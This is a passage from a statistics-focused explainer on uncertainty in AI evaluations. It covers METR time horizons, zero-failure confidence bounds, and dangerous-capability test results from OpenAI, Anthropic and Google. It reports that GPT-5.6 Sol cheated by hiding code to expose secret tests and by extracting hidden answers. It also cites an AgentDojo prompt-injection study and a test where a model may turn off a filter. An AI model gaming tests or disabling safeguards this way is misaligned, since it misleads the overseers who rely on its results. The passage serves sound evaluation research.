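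The uncertainty a bootstrap interval covers depends on what the analyst resamples. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates METR's trend to estimate when horizons would reach a working week or a working year. It resamples the models 10,000 times but not the tasks, and warns that its bands therefore omit the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

### Unstable upper limits for long horizons

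In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR gave a minimum because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the interval's upper end is well above the length of any task the model attempted.

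Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. Results on these long tasks largely determine where a strong model's logistic curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model solves 85% of one-hour tasks, its success rate on 16-hour tasks determines the rest of the curve.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 25% | 5.5 hours |
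| 35% | 7.7 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 65% | 75 hours |
| 75% | 1,900 hours |

Lowering the success rate on long tasks from 50% to 35% halves the horizon, but raising it from 50% to 65% makes the horizon almost five times as long. This is because a higher success rate on long tasks flattens the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Swings of 15 points are quite possible. If the model always solves or always fails each task, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 16 points with ten independent tasks and still 9 points with 31.

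A resample can also leave out the most informative tasks. If all of a model's failures on long tasks came from three of the 79 families, about 4.7% of resamples would contain none of those families. The upper limit marks off the highest 2.5% of horizons, so it would probably come from a resample in which the model never failed a long task.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to spend days completing each one to establish its length, and success may be too complex to score automatically.

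### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the scoring rule mattered more than the sampling error. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In some runs it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

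| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval under METR's usual rule contains neither of the other two estimates. A different decision about the same runs gives an estimate of 71 hours, which a reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" might think was practically ruled out.

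Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. It may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining runs are representative of the discarded ones. But a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, so discarding those runs would mainly remove tasks it would have failed.

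Discarding also left METR without any data for several informative long tasks, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of work at 2,000 hours a year. As in the table of 16-hour tasks, the curve was so flat in some resamples that it crossed 50% far beyond the data.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models from the long-term trend and from scores that OpenAI supplied on other benchmarks. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis from October, still describes METR's chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May.

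### Errors that resampling can't detect

The bootstrap estimates sampling error, which comes from the particular tasks and runs in the data. It doesn't detect mistakes that affect every resample in the same way. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. The mistake was in the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. All 10,000 resamples had gone through the same faulty calculation, so the published intervals didn't reveal the mistake.

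A 20% cut is small compared with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. At one doubling every seven months, it equals a little over two months of progress. METR found in its note that reasonable alternatives to its model generally give results inside the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty.

For some older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a different curve gives a horizon outside METR's 95% interval. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Their estimates predicted success on held-out task families better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons in the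 2-to-15-minute range.

Their result is consistent with the exponential growth in METR's chart, but it gives reason to distrust very long extrapolations. If the relationship between length and difficulty bends between 2 and 30 minutes, it may also bend beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. The figures of 270 and 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are both based on the assumption that the relationship stays straight.

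The human times can be wrong too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate. Measured times also depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues tried out tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The bootstrap copies each task's recorded length into the resamples unchanged, so it can't show whether the lengths are all too long or too short. A team can only find such errors by timing more people, checking the scoring and trying other curves, and it should report how much each check changes the result.

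### Resampling runs instead of tasks

If the bootstrap ignores the clustering of runs by task, it understates uncertainty as much as the formulas for coding benchmarks do. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks eight times each, always solving five and always failing the other five. Resampling the 80 runs gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points for the success rate, while resampling the ten tasks gives 15.8.

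In METR's data, a model's runs on the same task usually all have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if results depended only on the model and the task's length. METR's bootstrap allows for this because it draws whole task families first, but resampling individual rows of the public data would give intervals that are much too narrow.

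Resampling at every level has a smaller drawback in the opposite direction. It may make METR's intervals somewhat too wide as estimates of sampling error alone. The observed success rate on a task already includes random variation from its particular runs, and redrawing the runs adds that variation again. Redrawing tasks within families does the same. The effect of redrawing runs is probably small, though, when the runs on most tasks either all succeed or all fail.

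### Too few clusters

Resampling whole clusters works well only with enough clusters. With five equally large clusters, the bootstrap's standard error for an average is typically about 11% too small, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average. Five values are also too few to estimate a spread reliably. The usual correction widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors on each side, but the simple percentile method doesn't include it. As a result, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 85% of the time, even if the cluster averages follow a bell curve. Taking 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because the data still come from five clusters.

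METR's 79 families are enough to avoid this problem for an average over the whole suite. But the upper limit of the interval for a long time horizon depends mainly on the far smaller number of families that contain long tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses the same issue at the planning stage by basing an evaluation's expected precision on the number of sources its problems come from.

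Formulas don't necessarily give better intervals. In one set of simulations, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster of questions its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. In small samples, normal intervals had the wrong coverage even with the correction for clustering that Miller recommends.

### No failures and no width

When a test has no failures, the bootstrap gives the zero-width interval described earlier. In *When Consent Outlives Context* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested six models on 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. They measured how much a change in the agent's stored permissions increased the success rate of attacks, and computed intervals from 2,000 resamples of the attack targets. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the increase was 35.1 percentage points, with an interval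 of 30.6 to 39.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had no successful attacks in either condition, so its estimate was 0.0, and the table lists "Degenerate" instead of an interval.

That label is much better than printing "0.0 to 0.0", which would look like the most precise result in the table. An upper bound would have been even more useful. If the 508 cases were independent, the exact method for zero counts would put the attack success rate below 0.6%. Cases that share a target are not independent, so the calculation should use the number of targets, which gives a higher bound.

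The bootstrap is already unreliable when there are only a few failures. With one failure in 20 independent runs, 36% of resamples contain no failure and very few contain more than three, so the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 15%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 24.9%. In the AgentDojo study, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 0.4% of the time, or in about two cases. The interval, 0.0% to 1.1%, starts at zero even though some attacks succeeded.

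### Choosing an interval for small samples

Bowyer and colleagues ran 80,000 tests in the simulations described earlier. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, used 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

Bootstrap and normal intervals had too little coverage, and other methods reached the same coverage with shorter intervals. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals that the researchers recommend came close to the stated coverage even in very small samples. In a real benchmark of tool use with 20 questions, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 0% or 100%.

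The Bayesian interval is easy to compute. With a prior that treats every accuracy as equally plausible, the accuracy after S successes in N runs follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 successes in 20 runs, this gives 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The Bayesian interval excludes 100% because it leaves out 2.5% of the distribution at each end, so a one-sided bound makes more sense after a test without failures.

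These simulations concern success rates, for which good formulas exist. The bootstrap is still the right tool for a quantity without a simple formula, if the data contain a mix of results from many independent clusters. A time horizon within the range of METR's tasks meets these conditions reasonably well. If testers report groups of tasks separately, they can resample within each group.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether various measures of an agent's confidence predict its success, using five models and four sets of 50 to 200 tasks. Its main result was the AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a successful run above a failed one (the same quantity as the AUC in the flight-delay study). Each run is used in many of these comparisons, so they are not independent and the binomial formulas don't apply. Bouchard and Chauhan instead computed bootstrap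 intervals by resampling whole tasks. Even where at least 20 runs had the less common outcome (success or failure), the typical interval extended 0.10 to either side, for example from 0.60 to 0.80 for a score of 0.70. They therefore treated their rankings of individual measures as descriptive and relied on patterns that recurred across models and on paired comparisons.

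## Failure-free testing in medicine, flight software and driverless cars

Doctors and engineers had to interpret tests without failures long before anyone tested AI agents. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in a medical journal. The paper corrected the mistake of inferring zero risk from zero observed failures, and it made the rule of three (derived above) familiar to doctors.

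Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example about a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. With the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time. Showing that the new agent is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

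Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The researchers called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

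A record with no failures is even weaker evidence when someone selects it for having none. *The zero mortality paradox in surgery* compares hospitals that had reported no deaths from an operation with other hospitals. Its summary gives full results for four operations. For three of them, the two groups had similar death rates later. For removal of pancreatic cancer, the hospitals with no earlier deaths did worse, and 11.2% of their patients died, compared with 8.7% elsewhere. Luck probably explains much of this. A hospital with a true death rate of 8.7% has a 40% chance of no deaths in 10 operations but only a 1% chance in 50, so a list of hospitals with no deaths will include many that rarely perform the operation.

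### Flight software

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement excluded software faults, but they see no good reason to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

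For a system that runs continuously, the rule of three works with hours instead of runs. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They calculated the average time to first failure for a system that exactly meets this requirement. Failure-free testing must last three times as long to bring the 95% upper bound down to the requirement.

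| Copies on test | Average time to first failure | Failure-free time for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers hoped to shorten the test by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show why this is difficult, using data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.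 Butler and Finelli extrapolated one program's progress to the required reliability and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

These test times are so long partly because flight software works so fast. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs per second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act is therefore much easier to test than an autopilot, if testers can simulate the emergencies realistically.

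### Driverless cars

Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Their answer for deaths, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises, was 275 million miles without a fatal crash, at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same result:

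3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

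A car twice as safe as human drivers would complete the 275-million-mile test without a death only 22% of the time. Allowing some deaths and estimating the rate takes much longer. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would need 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months. His point is fair, but a fleet of that size would already be in public use, so other road users would be exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to measure. Strigini (2025) defended the calculation as a straightforward inference from accident-free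 driving, assuming that neither the system nor how people use it changes.

### The Bayesian reading of a zero

An upper bound doesn't give the probability that the next runs will go well. For that, an analyst needs a prior, as for the credible interval described earlier. With a uniform prior (every rate equally plausible), the distribution of the failure rate p after n clean runs is (n+1)(1−p)^n. The probability that the next m runs are also clean is the average of (1−p)^m over this distribution:

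∫ (1−p)^m · (n+1)(1−p)^n dp = (n+1)/(n+m+1).

When the number of new runs, m, equals the number of clean test runs, n, the probability that all the new runs are clean is (n+1)/(2n+1), or about one half. It is 51.2% after 20 clean runs and 50.1% after 300. A longer test doesn't improve these odds, because the future period gets longer too. To be 99% sure of m clean runs in service, testers would need about 99 times as many clean runs in testing.

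The answer depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues point out that a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction, which no radiologist would believe. They also show that the priors statisticians use to express ignorance give different results when the count is zero. The table applies three priors to the 167 patients. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Winkler and colleagues based the last prior on the old agent's record.

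| Prior | 95% upper limit on the risk | Chance that the next 167 patients have no reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1.1% | 71% |
| Based on the old agent | 0.11% | 97% |

The last prior is based on two judgements: that the new agent's expected risk is 0.15%, like the old one's, and that there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Both seem reasonable, but the curve fitted to them also puts about half its probability on risks below one in a billion, which is a much stronger assumption than either judgement. This explains how a clean record in 167 patients could lower the expected risk from 0.15% to 0.022%, even though the old agent would usually have produced the same record.

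Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an input to another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial of screening for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that bound for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000 gives about a 2% chance that she was ill. Smith and his colleagues instead used the mean of their Bayesian distribution for the false-positive rate, 0.007%, and got 5%, so the more cautious assumption about the test had made the illness look less likely.

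### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers later developed methods that don't need a complete prior. An expert states only a claim they can defend, and the analyst works out the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with that claim could give.

Suppose an engineer gives a probability θ that a program has no dangerous fault at all, and says nothing about how often it would fail otherwise. If a faulty program failed often, the test would probably have exposed it. If it failed extremely rarely, it would probably survive the next n runs too. The least favourable failure rate lies in between, and after n clean runs it gives a probability of

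2√θ / (1 + √θ)

that the next n runs are also clean. For θ = 50% this is 83%, whatever the value of n, and for θ = 10% it is 48%. For θ = 0 it is zero, because the least favourable prior then puts all its probability on a high failure rate and leaves luck as the only explanation for the clean test. Without any prior claim, a clean record guarantees nothing about future runs.

Nobody could plausibly claim a failure rate of exactly zero for an agent that chooses its words at random. A claim that the rate is very low can do similar work. Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the limit that testers want to establish. The least favourable prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate is at most b is then at least

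θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−b)^n].

The table shows how many failure-free runs are needed to be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%, if the prior claim is that the rate is at most 0.01%.

| Confidence in the prior claim | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 436 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 80% | 157 |
| 90% | 76 |

The classical bound requires 299 clean runs, about as many as an engineer who is 50% confident beforehand needs here. A more sceptical engineer needs more runs than the rule of three gives. The calculation is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the engineer left unspecified, so if a prior confidence of 80% was too optimistic, 157 runs are too few.

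### Evidence from outside the test

Before testing a whole system, an engineer can justify confidence in it with evidence from the design, mathematical proof, component tests and past operation. Each kind of evidence needs an assumption to connect it to the system's failure rate.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. It doesn't show that the specification covers every danger, or that the hardware will run the program correctly. *Design for Validation* proposes designing systems from the start so that engineers can validate them rigorously and their reliability doesn't depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately. The paper was a response to aircraft such as the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight software. Britain's aviation authority certified the A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted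 that it couldn't fully verify the software.

Tests of components can support very strong claims about a whole system if the components fail independently. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one flight in 100,000, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both versions fail on one flight in 10 billion. But if 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the rate is one in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that testers can't establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates, since that would take as long as testing the whole system. They also consider the theoretical arguments for independence too weak, partly because experiments with separately written programs have cast doubt on it. Testing the steps of an agent's task separately also raises the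 question of whether failures are independent.

An earlier product's use can supply far more hours of evidence than any test, but that product has to resemble the new one in the ways that affect failure. If testers know how common failure-prone situations are in normal use, they can also concentrate on those situations and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence can justify stronger claims than testing alone, but conclude that it still can't validate the reliability levels demanded of flight software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most critical category, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The argument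 against relying on testing alone is much weaker for an agent that has to fail less than once in 1,000 uses, because 3,000 runs without a failure may be expensive but are possible.

### Changes after testing

All of these calculations assume that the failure rate in service is the same as in the test. A repair breaks this assumption even when it is meant to make the system safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Confidence in the repaired version has to come from a new period without failures or from good evidence that the repair did no harm.

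A change in use can have the same effect even if the software stays the same. Suppose a customer-service agent fails on 1% of refund requests and never on anything else. If refunds make up 1% of the test, the agent's failure rate is 0.01%, and it has a 97% chance of passing all of 300 runs. If refunds make up 30% of its work after release, its failure rate rises to 0.3%, and it has a 59% chance of failing at least once in 300 uses. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Testers can reduce the problem by matching the test to the expected use, but users may change what they ask for once they learn what the agent can do.

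Independence can fail after release as well. A fleet of cars can receive the same faulty software update on the same night, so a million miles driven by 1,000 cars may contain many failures with a single cause. An agent's developer can also replace the underlying model after release, its owner can connect new tools, and the websites it visits can change without notice. If the model changes after 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound of 1.0% applies only to the old version. The old runs can still support a prior claim about the new version, such as that it is probably no worse, but the developer has to defend that claim with evidence about what changed.

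## Zero successes in dangerous-capability tests

AI developers test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. If the agent never succeeds, they may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Results that three developers published in 2025 show how much this conclusion depends on what they counted and which tools the agent had.

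OpenAI published its results for o3-mini in a system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model. On one task, which involved the protein-structure program AlphaFold, o3-mini scored 0% over 10 runs, so the upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%. But the same table contains scores of 17%, 83% and 92%, which can't come from 10 runs but would fit 2, 10 and 11 successes in 12. If the AlphaFold task also had 12 runs, the bound is 22.1%. OpenAI also labels the scores pass@10, although an estimate of pass@10 from 10 runs of one task can only be 0% or 100%. The two bounds differ only slightly, but readers can't be confident in either without knowing the number of runs.

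Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet four challenges that required attacks across several connected machines, two rated easy and two medium. The model solved none of them in 30 attempts at each. This result helped determine whether Anthropic would run harder tests. Its rules called for them if the model solved medium challenges in networks, "pwn" (exploiting flaws in software on remote servers) and any one other category, or if experts judged that the model would greatly help unskilled attackers. Claude solved medium challenges in web security and cryptography, but neither of the two in networks and neither of the two in pwn. After 0 of 2, the upper bound on the success rate for medium challenges in each category is 77.6%, so the evidence that left the first condition unmet was very weak.

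Gemini 2.5 Pro's record is less clear. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists 1 solved out of 13 hard hacking challenges for the March version. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a later technical report, describes the hard challenges as still too difficult for the Gemini 2.5 models, which had 5 to 30 attempts at each challenge in the suite. With 13 challenges, the upper bound is 20.6% if a model solves none and 31.6% if it solves one. A developer who tests several versions should therefore publish every result, because a zero from one version looks much more reassuring without the success from another.

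### Counting attempts or challenges

Claude's zero on the network challenges supports several different bounds.

| Claim | Upper bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt on these four challenges | 2.5% | Attempts are independent |
| Success rate per attempt on any one of the four | 9.5% | Attempts at that challenge are independent |
| Chance of solving a new, similar challenge within 30 attempts | 52.7% | The four challenges are a random sample |

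The first bound treats the data as 0 successes in 120 attempts, and the last treats them as 0 of 4 challenges solved. The two are equivalent if all 120 attempts are independent and have the same success rate, because an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time has a 52.7% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. They disagree when challenges differ in difficulty. A model that always solved half of all network challenges and never solved the rest would fail all four about 6% of the time. Its average success rate per attempt on new challenges would be 50%, so a bound of 2.5% would be very misleading.

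If the correlation between two attempts at the same challenge is only 0.1, the design effect for clustered runs reduces 120 attempts to the equivalent of about 31 independent ones, and the bound for new challenges rises to roughly 9%. Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from failures alone, so they need other evidence that the attempts are independent, such as transcripts in which the agent tries different approaches and fails for different reasons. If the agent fails every time because it can't operate the same scanning program, the later attempts add little information.

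The bound of 52.7% avoids this problem but needs an argument about how the testers chose the challenges. Anthropic's partners built the four network challenges specially, so the model had probably not seen them in training. But they didn't draw them at random from the networks that criminals attack, which may be easier or harder. Anthropic did not run its hardest challenges because the model had solved only 4 of 13 medium ones. This seems reasonable if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model, but the zero covers only easy and medium network challenges.

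The choice of unit also affects zeros from larger suites. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 trials on each of 11 tests of situational awareness, meaning here the ability to work out and change the conditions under which it operates. In one test, the model is asked to write an angry email and may first have to turn off a filter for swear words. The model had no successes on eight of the tests, so the upper bound for each of those is 5.8%. It would be wrong to pool the eight tests into 400 trials and report a bound of 0.7%, because they were selected only because they had no successes. On one of the other three, the model succeeded in 42% of trials.

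Publishing many bounds also increases the chance that at least one is wrong. To have 95% confidence that its bounds for all 11 tests held at once, Google could divide the 5% error probability by 11. The bound for a test with no successes in 50 trials would then be 10.2%.

The number of challenges a model solves depends partly on how many attempts it gets at each one. On a newer suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard challenges, which Google presents as a significant increase over earlier models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while the other models had 10 to 30. An agent that succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 26% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 10 attempts, and a 78% chance in 50. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra attempts, and the earlier models might have solved more challenges if they had been given more attempts.

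### Zeros caused by tools or refusals

A confidence bound applies to the agent as tested, including its tools. For example, one task in OpenAI's table was to order DNA from a supplier. OpenAI tested o3-mini on this task with and without a harness for operating a web browser. It also tested a version that it had trained not to refuse harmful requests, without the usual safety training.

| Version of o3-mini | Without the browser harness | With the browser harness |
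|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 0% | 92% |
| With safety training | 0% | 0% |

If the first zero came from ten runs, the upper bound on the success rate would be 25.9%, yet the same model succeeded 92% of the time with a better tool. The bound applied only to runs without that tool, so the two results are consistent. The zero in the bottom right probably reflects refusals, since the version without safety training could do the task. That zero is evidence about the safeguards, and someone who bypassed them might get a success rate close to 92%.

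On the AlphaFold task, by contrast, all four combinations scored 0%, so neither the browser harness nor the removal of safety training was enough to produce a success. OpenAI did record a 10% success rate for a specially trained version of GPT-4o, which is evidence that the task was solvable.

In another test, o3-mini scored 0% at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI suspected that the model had misunderstood the format for using its tools. The model kept trying to call a command-line tool that didn't exist, despite repeated corrections. More runs with the same harness would have lowered the upper bound on its success rate without showing whether it could write the code.

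OpenAI describes all of these results as lower bounds on the model's capability, because better prompts, tools or further training could raise them. The results can still have a statistical upper bound, because that bound applies only to the success rate under the tested conditions.

Anthropic also tested a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the usual safeguards to address refusals, but the tools probably still affected the results. In a separate test, Claude used a specialised attack harness called Incalmo, which handled many low-level actions and decisions. Claude had five trials on each of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and it extracted all the target data at least once on two of them. These tasks differed from the four network challenges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Anthropic also notes that Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios.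 Still, a summary that mentioned only the 0 of 4 would have left out the model's most worrying result.

### From failed milestones to a whole task

Some dangerous tasks have so many steps that an agent almost never completes them. Testers can learn more by dividing such a task into milestones and starting the agent at each one, with the earlier milestones already completed. *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google, 2024) used this method. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone of one four-milestone task.

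Forty failures are the starting point for the calculation of 169 or 10 attempts mentioned earlier. Let p₁ to p₄ be a model's success rates at the four milestones. If the runs are independent, the probability that all forty fail is

(1−p₁)¹⁰ · (1−p₂)¹⁰ · (1−p₃)¹⁰ · (1−p₄)¹⁰.

At 97.5% confidence, the analyst considers every combination of rates for which this probability is at least 2.5%, and looks for the one that makes the whole task most likely to succeed. For one uninterrupted pass through the task, the probability of success is p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄, which is highest when the four rates are equal. The least favourable common rate therefore solves

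(1−p)⁴⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 8.8%. The probability of an uninterrupted pass is then p⁴, or about 0.00006 (one in 16,600).

Calculating a separate bound for each milestone would be much too pessimistic. Ten failures at one milestone give a 97.5% bound of 30.8%, and multiplying four such bounds gives 0.9%, which is 150 times as high. But an agent with a 30.8% success rate at all four milestones would fail all forty runs only about 4 times in 10 million. The rate at one milestone could be that high only if the agent almost never succeeded at the other three.

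Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian upper limit of just under one in 2,700 for a single pass. This limit assumes a uniform prior for each milestone, so it has a different meaning from the confidence bound. Neither figure is an upper limit on the risk from an agent that makes repeated attempts.

For repeated attempts, the risk depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose each failure sends it back to the beginning. To complete the task it needs four successes in a row, and within B attempts such a series can end at attempt 4, 5 or any later one up to B. That makes B − 3 possible endings, each with a probability of at most p⁴, so the risk is at most

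(B − 3) · p⁴.

For B = 169, this is 166 × 0.0000602, or just under 1%. The count slightly overestimates the risk, because the final series can begin only at the start or straight after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a computer-assisted calculation to extend the limit to 185 attempts, each at a single milestone. The limit is 166 when counted in complete trials, which run from the first milestone until the agent fails or finishes.

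If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. The binomial distribution gives a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10. At the same 8.8% success rate, an agent that kept its progress over 169 attempts would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

Many tasks fall between these extremes. A stolen password may still work after the next step of an attack fails, but a failed login may alert the owner and force the attacker to start again. The same kind of count works for a task with one checkpoint halfway, after the second milestone. The last column of the table gives the approximate increase in failed test runs needed to support ten times as many attempts at the same risk, when there are many attempts and the risk is small.

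| After a failure, the agent returns to | Attempts with at most a 1% risk | Test runs needed for ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 169 | 1.8 times as many |
| The latest checkpoint, with one halfway | 20 | 3.2 times as many |
| The same milestone | 10 | 10 times as many |

The gap is much wider for very long campaigns. Suppose a developer wants to show that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, for a four-milestone task, the smallest test that could show this needs about 1,200 failed runs if the agent always starts over, and 16 million if it keeps its progress.

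Checkpoints also affect which milestones are worth testing. If a task consists of a stretch of three milestones and a separate fourth one, an agent with enough attempts will almost certainly get past the fourth. Testing that milestone further adds almost nothing, so the testers should divide their runs equally among the other three. They have to plan this before seeing any results, because choosing the milestones afterwards would invalidate the stated confidence level.

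### Changes between testing and deployment

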